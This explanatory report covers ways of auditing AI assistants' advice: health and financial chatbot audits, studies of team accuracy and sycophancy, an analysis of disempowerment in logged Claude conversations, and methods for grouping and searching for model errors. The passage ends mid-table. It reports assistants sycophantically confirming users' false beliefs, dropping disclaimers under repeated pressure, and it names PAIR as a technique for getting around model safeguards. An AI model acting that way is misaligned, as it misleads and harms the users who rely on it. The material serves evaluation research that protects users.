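Suppose the LLM catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If it flags 12% of all answers, the corrected share of bad answers is 9.3%. If it flags 6%, the corrected share is only 1.3%, and about four in five flags are false alarms. To estimate the catch rate, people have to check a sample that includes answers the LLM passed as good.

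### Half of health answers, most financial answers

Two widely reported audits from 2026 show how much the choice of questions and the marking rule can affect the result.

The first appeared in the journal *BMJ Open* in April. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects and collected 250 answers. Two experts in each subject rated them. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. Graders paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including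 19.6% of all answers that were highly problematic. The chatbots refused to answer only twice.

Answers to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, did worse than answers to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. The closed column and the middle row below were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| | Open-ended (125 answers) | Closed (125 answers) |
|---|---|---|
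| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 (27%) | 41 (33%) |
| Not problematic | 51 (41%) | 75 (60%) |

Nearly all of the difference is in the most serious category. This may be entirely because a list gives the assistant more chances to include something bad. The difference still matters, because people rarely ask for advice with a closed question.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of the answers were problematic, according to the news site Stuff. They did worst on nutrition and were also below average on athletic performance and stem cells. The differences between chatbots were mostly small. For a team looking for areas where errors are common, the ranking of subjects is the most interesting result, but it is based on only ten questions per subject. All five chatbots were asked the same ten, so one unusually leading question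 about diets could have produced five bad answers.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, in areas where misinformation was already common, so the 49.6% isn't an estimate of how often chatbots give bad health advice. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated the problem. The models were more than a year old when the audit appeared and are now well out of date.

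Other studies have found lower rates with different questions and definitions. The rosacea paper cites work by Draelos and colleagues on questions from patients seeking advice, in which 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's were problematic, and the unsafe share ranged from 5% to 13%. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which tested 2026 models on a wrist injury, found something inaccurate or misleading in 8 of 44 answers and nothing potentially harmful. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. These figures don't establish steady improvement, because the subjects and standards differ. And with only 11 answers from each chatbot, one that made no errors could still have a true error rate of more than 20%.

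In the second audit, Saturn, a British firm that supplies AI to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, on subjects including pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 current models passed 43% of the time on average and failed 57%. The best, Claude Opus 5, passed 61%. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

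Most of these failures involved incomplete answers, so calling them "wrong" is misleading. To pass, an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under such a rule, an assistant that includes each of eight required items 90% of the time, independently, passes only 43% of the time. Missing figures, limits or deadlines accounted for 18.4% of the failures, other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%, invented rules for 6.1% and out-of-date rules for 2.3%. If each failed answer had one type of fault, about 32% of all answers were incomplete and about 5% contained an invented or out-of-date rule. The remaining 20% or so had other faults that Randall's article doesn't break down.

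A strict standard is still defensible, because someone who never hears about a tax deadline may lose more than someone who gets a false but harmless detail. But it measures completeness, and a reader who mistakes the 57% for a rate of false statements will think much worse of the assistants than the evidence warrants. Five staff members at Money graded answers to 25 financial questions using letter grades, which allow credit for a mostly good answer, and admitted that the grades were subjective.

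Saturn also has a commercial interest in how reliable people think general chatbots are. The public summary of its *Artificial Authority* (2026) credits the testing to Saturn's own "domain team" and doesn't explain how the team chose the questions or how well graders agreed. I would therefore put little weight on the headline result and more on the individual errors, which anyone can check. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reports that one model claimed a graduate could stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad, and that a Gemini model told a borrower a mortgage payment holiday wouldn't affect their credit score.

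The comparison by difficulty is also useful, because every model faced the same standard. Accuracy was 54% on general questions that needed no calculation and 12% on questions that combined several tax rules with precise figures. Harder questions presumably had more required items, which would lower the pass rate even if the assistant handled each item equally well. To tell whether the assistant really makes more errors on harder questions, Saturn would have to compare the share of items correct at each difficulty level, as well as the share of answers that passed.

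### Why graders need the whole conversation

Even a perfect grade for the answer doesn't show what the user will end up believing. Team accuracy, which is how often a person working with the assistant reaches the right final answer, can differ a lot from the assistant's own accuracy.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers to the same cases with and without an LLM. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 pairs of answers, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one. Those figures imply that physicians with the LLM corrected about 109 of their 215 wrong answers and changed about 22 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Grading the LLM alone would not show that about half of the physicians' wrong answers stayed wrong.

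Members of the public have a harder task than these physicians, who received a prepared case and had the training to judge the LLM's reply. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and may not notice when the assistant has misunderstood. A test that gives the assistant a complete case will probably overestimate how well it serves patients, but we can't tell from the study of physicians by how much.

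Graders who read the whole conversation can also catch failures that depend on what the user said earlier, such as accepting a false premise. Gemini would have done this if the Shasta climbers had supplied the eight-hour figure themselves. To test for this, a team can ask about the same climb with and without the figure. If the assistant gives a longer time when asked directly but bases its packing advice on eight hours when the user supplies that figure, it had the relevant information and failed to use it to correct the user. In planted-error experiments, the assistant instead supplies the falsehood and the user has to catch it.

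Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested models on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The researchers rewrote the medical exam questions as messages from a worried relative, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". They found that training a model to be warmer can make its answers less accurate and more sycophantic, so developers have to grade the answers again even after a change meant to affect only the assistant's manner.

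Advice can also drift as a conversation goes on. Alice (2026), an AI safety company, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 126 financial conversations, applying the kind of pressure a hurried client might. It reports that by the seventh exchange, all three were naming specific stocks, telling the client what to buy or sell, or dropping their disclaimers. Alice's summary doesn't give the share of conversations in which this happened, the company has an interest in finding problems, and naming a stock isn't always bad advice. But a test that stopped after the first answer would have missed the change. To measure drift, a team could ask the seventh question again in a fresh conversation, with the necessary facts included, and compare the two answers.

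### Harm in real conversation logs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for potential harm to users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, randomly sampled from consumer use between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

The researchers studied "disempowerment", which is broader than error. A conversation counts if it could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, an assistant that writes someone's break-up message word for word may say nothing false. The first category, which the researchers call reality distortion potential, is the most relevant to finding wrong advice. In its severe form, the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

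To avoid reading users' messages, the researchers followed the method that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Clio*, in which AI models sort and summarize conversations so that people see only the patterns. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type of disempowerment. Where it found a moderate or severe risk, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or an action taken on a false belief. Finally, a program grouped descriptions of similar conversations, and a model summarized each group.

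Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. In some of these cases, users had cut off relationships or sent confrontational messages. The researchers think the last two rates are probably too low, because users may not realize anything went wrong or may not return to tell the assistant.

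The rates could also be too high. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would miss by more than one level only where the human had chosen "severe". False alarms also have a large effect on rare categories. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and if Opus had wrongly rated one in 2,000 of the others as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The rates could instead be too low, since the first screening missed a little over 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

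Comparisons between topics are somewhat safer, as long as the classifier makes similar mistakes in each. Moderate or severe potential for any type of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of use and had a rate below 1%, which pulls the overall average well below the rates for personal topics.

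In the logged conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed. These beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Outright fabrication was rare, so a grader who checks each answer for invented facts would pass many of these conversations. In most of the groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

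Users' own ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a separate collection of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A team that looked for bad advice by starting with the lowest-rated conversations would tend to miss them.

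## Grouping errors into regions that can be described

Once a team has graded its sample, it has a list of cases, each with a question, an answer, a grade and perhaps the type of error. A user can't learn much from 200 separate mistakes, so the team has to group errors that share something a user could recognize, and decide which groups are worth describing.

### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, decide this with coverage, a group's share of all the errors, and error ratio, its wrong answers divided by its right ones. Let D_w be the cases the assistant got wrong, D_c the cases it got right, and G the cases that fit some pattern. Then

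coverage(G) = |G ∩ D_w| ÷ |D_w|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ D_w| ÷ |G ∩ D_c|

The bars mean "number of cases in", and G ∩ D_w means the cases that fit the pattern and are also wrong.

Patterns can rank differently on the two numbers. Suppose an assistant got 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the team has found two patterns that share no cases.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 150 | 200 |
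| Right | 30 | 350 | 800 |
| Coverage | 15% | 75% | 100% |
| Error ratio | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Coverage × error ratio | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Stringham and colleagues consider a group worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means at least one answer in three is wrong. This cutoff keeps A and drops B. One of the methods they test multiplies the two numbers instead, which ranks B above A.

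A user who stops asking the assistant about A avoids 30 errors and loses 30 right answers. The user gives up little by following this rule, but it leaves 170 errors in the other 940 cases, so the error rate only falls from 20% to 18%. A user who stops asking about B lowers the error rate on the remaining questions to 10%, but gives up half of all questions and loses 350 right answers. "Don't use the assistant for this" may be reasonable advice for A, but for B it would be better to tell users to check the answer. They would check an average of 3.3 answers to catch one error, compared with two in A and five if they checked everything.

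A weakness of the product is that it tends to be higher for large groups, as the table shows. All 1,000 cases together score 0.25, which is more than A, although "all questions" isn't a pattern. Merging A and B would give 0.43, more than either scores alone, even if the two are unrelated. The product equals the square of the number of wrong answers in the group, divided by the number of right answers in the group and by the total number of errors, so it rises quickly with size. A search that maximizes it will tend to build large groups that people can describe only in vague terms like "complex questions".

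A cutoff has the opposite problem, because it ignores the size of the group. A group with three wrong answers and one right one has an error ratio of 3, and a group with no right answers has no defined ratio. A team that uses a cutoff therefore also needs a minimum group size.

The right cutoff also depends on the subject and the assistant. Stringham and colleagues suggest that a ratio of 0.33 might already deserve attention in medical diagnosis, and that finding the rare failures of a very accurate model may require even lower ratios. In the earlier invented example about combining medicines, 12 answers were wrong and 138 right, a ratio of 0.09. This is far below 0.5, yet the region accounted for most of the expected harm. To account for this, the team can weight each error by the chance that users follow it and the harm that would result, then calculate coverage from the weighted errors.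 If the team graded extra cases on some subjects, it also has to reweight them to match how often those subjects come up in real use.

### Searching over labelled attributes

The simplest way to find groups is to try every combination of labels. If each case has a subject, the user's level of experience and a note of whether the user supplied a figure, a program can look for the combinations with the most errors. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, showed how to do this exactly, without skipping any combination that might qualify. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) sets out the steps of the SliceLine method:

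1. Make a group for every single label, such as "subject: hiking".
2. Drop the groups that are smaller than a chosen minimum.
3. Score the rest on both size and error, with a setting that decides how much each counts, and keep a list of the worst.
4. Combine labels in pairs, such as "subject: hiking" with "user supplied a figure", then score the pairs and update the list.
5. Go on to larger combinations, up to a chosen limit.

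The search is difficult because labels can be combined in so many ways. Twenty attributes with five possible values each give 100 single labels, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. SliceLine reduces the work by ruling out many groups at once. If the minimum group size is 20 cases and only 15 cases are about hiking, every narrower group of hiking questions is also too small, so SliceLine skips them all.

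This search needs no separate step to describe the regions it finds, because the labels are already words. Its results are also easy to check. But a program that tries thousands of combinations will find some that look bad by chance, as *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) pointed out about an earlier method of this kind.

The bigger limitation for an AI assistant is that conversations come with few labels. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM to supply them. The team writes a criterion in ordinary words, such as "the user says how long the trip will take", and the LLM marks which texts meet it. Adding an attribute this way takes little effort, but somebody still has to think of the criterion. Searching separately for each kind of fault in the grading rubric can help, because a search for omissions alone may reveal a group that is hard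 to see among all the other errors.

### Searching for neighbourhoods of errors

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, wanted to find regions for which nobody had thought of a label. Their method uses the numbers in a model's last layer before the output as an embedding, since inputs that the model treats similarly lie close together there. It then moves a soft-edged ball through this space, looking for a place where the model does badly. Each case gets a weight:

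weight = max(1 − τ × squared distance from the centre, 0)

A case at the centre has a weight of 1, and cases far away have a weight of 0. The value τ sets how tight the ball is. The program adjusts the centre and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, where loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The total weight has to stay above a minimum, or the ball would shrink onto the single worst case. To find a second region, the program reduces the losses of the cases it has already covered and runs again.

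The researchers had to choose the minimum by eye. Balls with about 0.1% of the data were too small for them to see what the cases had in common, and balls with about 10% took in too many cases that the model handled well. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

For a model that guessed gender from photographs of faces, the first five regions were faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. In a language dataset that was supposed to be entirely in English, the method found Spanish text, which the researchers hadn't expected. But the method only grouped the cases, so people had to look through the photographs, or at summary statistics for text, to name each group.

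Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in the same year, added two features. According to *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023), it models each group's typical embedding together with the correct label and the model's prediction, so members of a group tend to look alike and share the same mistake, such as white dogs that the model classifies as cats. It also uses an embedding that holds both images and text, so it can find phrases close to a group and offer them as descriptions.

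Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that such descriptions come from an outside model and may have little to do with why the model under study failed. Their method avoids this problem, but it only works for image classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base the final answer on them, which chat assistants don't do. The objection matters less for teaching users than for repairing a model, because a user can benefit from a description that reliably predicts errors even if it doesn't explain them.

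Hua and colleagues adapted the approach to programs that classify text. After forming groups, they checked which of 38 linguistic features, such as passive voice or negation, were unusually common in each. For a program that judged whether sentences were grammatical, one group of errors consisted of sentences with misused prepositions, like "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on". Using a fixed list of features makes the descriptions dependable but limits them to those features.

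Embeddings are a doubtful guide to errors in advice because they mostly reflect a text's topic. Questions about mountains will lie close together whether or not the user supplied a time for the climb. If an assistant tends to accept users' figures in travel, cooking and personal finance, those errors will probably be scattered over three neighbourhoods, each also containing many good answers. An outside team also usually can't see the last layer of a commercial assistant, so it has to use a separate embedding model, which may group the cases differently.

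### Finding regions where people rely wrongly

Spotlight treats all errors alike, including those that users already catch. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called IntegrAI that takes people's behaviour into account. For each case, it needs the right answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gives without help, and whether a person with access to the AI relied on it.

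IntegrAI first works out the better decision for each case, which is to use the AI's answer if it is better than the person's own and to ignore it otherwise. It then looks for regions in an embedding, each defined by a centre, a radius and a weight for each dimension. Every region gets one instruction, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". It must contain between a minimum and a maximum share of the data, and a set proportion of its cases must call for the same decision.

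Among the regions that qualify, the algorithm looks for the one whose instruction would most improve people's results compared with what they do already. It then repeats the search for whatever improvement is left. If people already ignore the AI on some kind of question, instructing them to do so gains nothing, however many errors the region contains. IntegrAI therefore accounts for whether users follow wrong answers, which coverage and error ratio don't measure. The drawback is that the search can't start until after two rounds of data collection with human participants.

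The algorithm then has to put each region into words. If it simply asked an LLM to summarize the cases inside, the summary might fit many cases outside as well. So it looks for cases that show where the description is wrong:

1. Give the LLM 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and ask for a description that separates them.
2. Embed the description and find the case outside the region that is most similar to it. This is a case that the description seems to include but shouldn't.
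3. Find the case inside the region that is least similar to the description. This is a case that it seems to leave out.
4. Add both cases to the examples, ask for a new description, and repeat.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which people and an AI look for traffic lights in noisy pictures taken from a car. One region contained pictures of highways at night with no other cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and several kinds of weather, but not the empty road, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The search for counterexamples then found a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description was "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

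The same problem is likely to occur with advice, where the fault is often an omission. If an assistant's hiking plans never include a turnaround time, an LLM summarizing those plans may well not mention that it is missing. The LLM is more likely to notice the omission if it also sees plans that include a turnaround time.

### Asking an LLM what the errors have in common

Now that LLMs can read hundreds of cases at once, a team can skip the embedding. Stringham and colleagues did this with a method they call Direct. They gave GPT-4o all the cases a model got wrong and asked it to list the features that made an error likely. They told it to be specific, to account for as many of the errors as possible, and to avoid vague words such as "complex".

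An LLM that is shown only the errors may describe them by a feature that is also common among the correct answers. If most of the questions in a sample come from hikers, for example, "asks about a mountain" will describe most of the errors and most of the correct answers too.

D5, a method from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, compares two groups of texts. Error analysis is one of its uses, with the wrong cases as one group and the right cases as the other. An LLM sees a few random texts from each group, along with the purpose of the comparison, and proposes differences. It does this repeatedly with fresh samples until there are 60 proposals. A second model then goes through the texts and judges whether each proposal is true of each one. The score is

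validity = share of wrong cases that fit the description − share of right cases that fit it

D5 drops proposals whose difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also keep half the texts out of the search so that people can check the surviving descriptions on texts the system hasn't seen.

In the invented example above, A fits 15% of the wrong cases and about 4% of the right ones, so its validity is 11 percentage points. B fits 75% and 44%, so its validity is 31 points. Like the product, validity ranks B above A. But a description that fits every case has a validity of zero, so validity doesn't favor uninformative descriptions as the product does.

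Telling the LLM the purpose of the comparison matters because two groups of texts can differ in ways that are irrelevant to it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of comparing the style of high-scoring and low-scoring essays, where "achieves higher scores" is a true difference but not one of style. In their tests on artificial data with known differences, a version that knew the goal was right 12% more often than one that didn't. They also warn that D5 finds correlations, which may not be causes. If the wrong answers follow longer questions, D5 may report length when the real cause is that longer questions contain more of the user's own assumptions.

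### How well the methods recover known patterns

Teaching people IntegrAI's rules helped them with the traffic lights, but not with exam questions they answered using an LLM. To find out whether poor descriptions might be the reason, Stringham and colleagues tested several methods on errors whose patterns they already knew.

They used the mathematics and health questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions sorted by subject. The other collection, MathCAMPS, has 4,900 school mathematics problems, each tied to one of 49 educational standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. They counted every subject or standard with an error ratio above 0.5 as a known pattern. On MathCAMPS, the older GPT-3.5 had five known patterns, covering 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. On MMLU, two health subjects covered 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors, and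 every mathematics subject was a known pattern.

Each method had to describe the patterns without seeing the labels. Another LLM, o3-mini, compared the descriptions with the known patterns and scored them from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). After reading examples, the researchers judged that descriptions scoring 4 generally had enough detail to be useful, those scoring 3 often left out something important, and those scoring 2 were too inaccurate to teach. For abstract algebra, a description that mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups scored 4, while IntegrAI's description, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", scored 3.

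The table shows average scores when the methods were given only the questions, without the model's reasoning. The number of known patterns is in brackets. Mapper Graphs is an embedding method that builds overlapping clusters and merges neighbouring ones when this raises the product of coverage and error ratio.

| Model and questions | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
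| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

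Direct prompting scored 3.5 or more in five of the seven settings. IntegrAI scored at most 3.13 here and at most 3.25 in any version of the test. Noisy descriptions may therefore partly explain why teaching its rules didn't help with exam questions. However, this test ran IntegrAI without data on what people do, and using that data is what distinguishes it from the other methods.

Only Direct, a prompting method, stands out in the table, with an average of about 3.6, which is still closer to "often usable" than to "reliable". That doesn't establish Stringham and colleagues' broader conclusion that prompting works better than embeddings. D5 also uses prompting, and it did about as badly as IntegrAI. Mapper Graphs uses embeddings and clearly beat Direct on Claude Sonnet's errors.

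Showing the methods the model's step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Direct's score in three settings and lowered it in four, including a drop from 3.50 to 2.17 on health. D5's score fell in five settings. When the researchers read the weaker descriptions, they found more general remarks about complexity and the number of steps, and fewer remarks about mathematical topics.

D5 did worse than Direct, which is surprising because D5 sees the right answers and Direct doesn't. This may be because Direct reads all the errors together, while D5 proposes differences from a few random cases at a time. Another possible reason is that the test scores descriptions on how well they match a subject label, whether or not they separate errors from successes. If D5 had found that a model fails on fractions only in word problems, that description might be more useful than the official standard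 and still get a mediocre score.

How the scores were combined is also somewhat unclear. The paper describes an average over the known patterns, which would penalize a method for missing one, but a worked example in its appendix uses the best match for each generated description. If the researchers calculated all the scores that way, a method could describe the same pattern five times, miss the other four and still score well. The scorer seems reasonably sound, since its ratings of Direct's descriptions agreed closely with a person's (a weighted kappa of 0.74 or 0.84, depending on how heavily large disagreements count).

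### Why patterns in advice are harder to find

School subjects are nearly ideal patterns for these methods to find. The subject is usually obvious from the question, and LLMs are trained on many texts that use the same names for the same topics. Each answer is marked either right or wrong. On MMLU mathematics, every subject was a known pattern, so a method could do well just by listing the kinds of mathematics in the questions. The methods were also given the number of patterns to look for, which a team working with real errors doesn't know.

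Failures in advice often depend on how the user and the assistant interact. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, for example, distorted beliefs mostly came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already thought, and they often grew over many messages. A method that uses only the user's first question would miss this pattern, so it would need the whole conversation and probably the grader's note on what went wrong.

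A correct description of a region may still be useless to the person who needs it. "The assistant goes wrong when the user has a false belief about the route" could describe a real region very well, but users with a false belief don't know they have one. "The assistant rarely questions a time or distance that you give it" covers much the same cases, and users can tell when it applies. The test by Stringham and colleagues doesn't measure whether users can recognize the situation described, which may matter at least as much as finding the region when the goal is to advise them.

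Their test also counts only the patterns that a method recovers, not the plausible but false ones it would add with no limit on how many it could propose. The scores therefore probably overstate how well these methods would do on a file of bad advice, although nobody has yet run that comparison.

### Newer methods for text

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to group questions by the skill they require rather than by surface topic. An LLM describes the skill each question requires without mentioning the question's particular content, and the method embeds these descriptions instead of the questions. A clustering program then repeatedly divides the questions into smaller groups until each question stands alone. Finally, an LLM names each group by summarizing the smaller groups inside it, working from the bottom of the resulting tree up.

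To find weaknesses, a program starts with the broadest groups and works down. It reports a group only if accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold in that group and in all its reasonably large subgroups. If a model does badly on algebra as a whole but well on basic operations, the program doesn't report "algebra". It checks the narrower groups and may find that the problem is abstract algebra. On one collection of mathematics problems, for example, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right when it had to count combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% when it had to analyse geometric relationships with trigonometry.

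Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods, one of them a predecessor of D5. Each method found groups using one part of the data, and performance on the rest was lowest in EvalTree's groups. They also simulated results for a hypothetical model with ten planted weaknesses, which EvalTree generally recovered better than the other methods did. Finding 20 weaknesses with EvalTree cost about a twentieth as much in LLM use as with the predecessor of D5, and about an eighth as much as with the other method.

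One of the two main datasets came from real conversations with a chatbot, which are closer to advice than exam questions are. But a "failure" there meant that one small model's reply was judged worse than another's, so the experiment shows where a model is weaker than a rival, not where it misleads users. The tree also depends on the skills the LLM names. If an assistant gives bad advice whenever the user sounds confident, and the skill descriptions don't mention confidence, those errors will be scattered across the tree. A team could ask the LLM to describe the user's situation instead of the skill, though I don't know of anyone who has tested this.

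EvalTree also found a group of sensitive requests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, in which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of those requests were toxic, and the voters had preferred models that complied over those that refused, so the weakness was in the grading. Before a team tells users about a region, it should read some of the cases to make sure that the assistant was really wrong.

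Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, instead look for where one language model does better than another. For every word in a large collection of texts, they combine an embedding of the word in its context with the probability each model gave it. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each word as a combination of a few features from a list of 3,000. An LLM names each feature based on the words that express it most strongly, and people correct or discard bad names.

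BehaviorBox's groups can overlap, unlike EvalTree's, because one word can have several features. This would suit advice, where one conversation can involve both an inexperienced user and a figure that the assistant should have questioned. BehaviorBox found very fine differences between models. For instance, larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, and models trained for chat were better at predicting conversational phrases. Two models with almost the same average performance could differ in many such ways.

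But a model that predicts the next word well may still give bad advice, and the method needs word probabilities that many commercial assistants don't provide. Here, it would most plausibly help a developer who is about to replace one model with another and wants ideas about where the two differ. The developer would still have to grade answers in those areas to find out whether the differences matter.

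### Choosing a method

The best starting point depends mainly on what data the team already has.

| What the team has | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels on every case | SliceLine | It misses anything the labels don't capture |
| A few hundred errors and few labels | Direct prompting | The description may fit the right answers equally well |
| Thousands of graded cases, right and wrong | EvalTree | Faults that cut across skills get scattered |
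| Records of when people relied on the assistant | IntegrAI | The descriptions may be too vague to teach |
| Access to a model's last layer | Spotlight | Someone has to work out what each group means |

For most teams that study advice, direct prompting is probably the best first attempt, because it is inexpensive to run and did best in the only comparison of this kind. It makes sense to run the prompt several times, changing the order of the cases each time, and to include the graders' notes on each fault. A description that appears only once is less trustworthy than one that recurs in different words. If there are too many errors for one prompt, the team can split them by subject or kind of fault.

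Whichever method produced the description, the team should then recalculate coverage and error ratio using only its wording. Users will see only the description, and it may fit a very different set of cases from the ones the program grouped. Suppose a program finds a cluster of 30 wrong and 30 right answers, and an LLM describes it as "questions about planning a climb". Across all 1,000 cases, that description fits 40 wrong answers and 160 right ones. The error ratio has fallen from 1.0 to 0.25, the same as the assistant's overall ratio, so the description doesn't help users spot likely errors. A narrower description, "the user says how long the climb will take", might fit 28 wrong answers and 22 right ones, a ratio of about 1.3.

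An LLM can do this sorting the way Yang and colleagues propose, as long as people check a sample of its decisions. The LLM should see only what users will know when they apply the rule. If the rule is meant to help users decide whether to ask a question, the LLM shouldn't see the assistant's answer. A description that can be applied only after reading the answer belongs in a warning beside that answer.

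## Searching for failures that the collected cases miss

A team can only group errors it has already collected. Suppose an assistant gets half its answers wrong on a subject that comes up in one conversation in a thousand. A random sample of 400 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no error on that subject, and a single error wouldn't form a group anyway. If the assistant is new, or a company is about to offer it to a different kind of user, the team may have no relevant conversations.

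An active search creates its own cases. A program proposes a question, gets the assistant's answer, checks it against evidence, and uses the result to choose the next question. The game in *Beat the Machine* paid people to propose cases. LLMs can now do this instead, which makes it cheap to try hundreds of questions.

### How ProbeLLM chooses its next question

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a program that searches for an LLM's failures by growing trees of questions. It starts with questions from existing tests that the model has already failed. Each point in a tree, called a node, holds a question, its correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the model failed. The program adds a node by writing a new question based on an old one, and it does this differently in each of two trees:

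- The Macro tree looks for new topics. The program clusters the questions so far by their embeddings, picks a typical one from each cluster, and asks an LLM for a question on a topic unlike any of them.
- The Micro tree looks for more failures like a known one. The LLM keeps the topic but changes a detail, such as a name.

To decide which tree to extend, and from which node, the program scores each option:

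score = failures ÷ tries + β × √(log of the parent node's tries ÷ tries)

"Tries" counts the new questions the program has written from a node or its descendants. The first term favours options that have often produced failures, the second favours options with few tries, and β sets the balance between them.

Suppose the program has written 12 questions. Ten were about hiking times, and the assistant failed six of those. Two were about opening hours, and the assistant got both right. With β = 1, hiking times score 1.10 and opening hours 1.11, so the program writes its next question about opening hours. With β = 0.5, the scores are 0.85 and 0.56, so it writes about hiking times instead.

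A wrong reference answer would make a correct answer look like a failure. To reduce this risk, ProbeLLM uses only questions with definite answers, and the LLM that writes them can search the web or run Python code to work out the reference answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's answer with it.

The program finally groups single failures into "failure modes", the paper's term for recurring patterns of error. Clustering ordinary embeddings would mostly group the failures by topic, so an LLM first describes how each answer went wrong, and the program embeds that description together with the question before clustering. For each cluster, an LLM then describes the pattern from a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the model got right. Like IntegrAI's counterexamples, these pairs should stop the LLM from describing the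 pattern too broadly.

One failure mode concerned database design. The model stored authors' names in a table of books even though it had also set up a separate table of authors, so anyone correcting a name would have to change it in both tables.

### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, none of them current flagships. For each model, they ran 100 steps of the search from each of five test collections, or 500 steps in total. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions for less than 10 cents each on average. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection.

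The researchers also ran two earlier methods on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. AutoDetect identifies topics behind low-scoring answers and writes harder questions about them. PAIR, a method designed to get around a model's safeguards, repeatedly rewrites a question. The table shows the share of questions the model failed.

| Starting collection | ProbeLLM | AutoDetect | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 86% | 67% | 46% |
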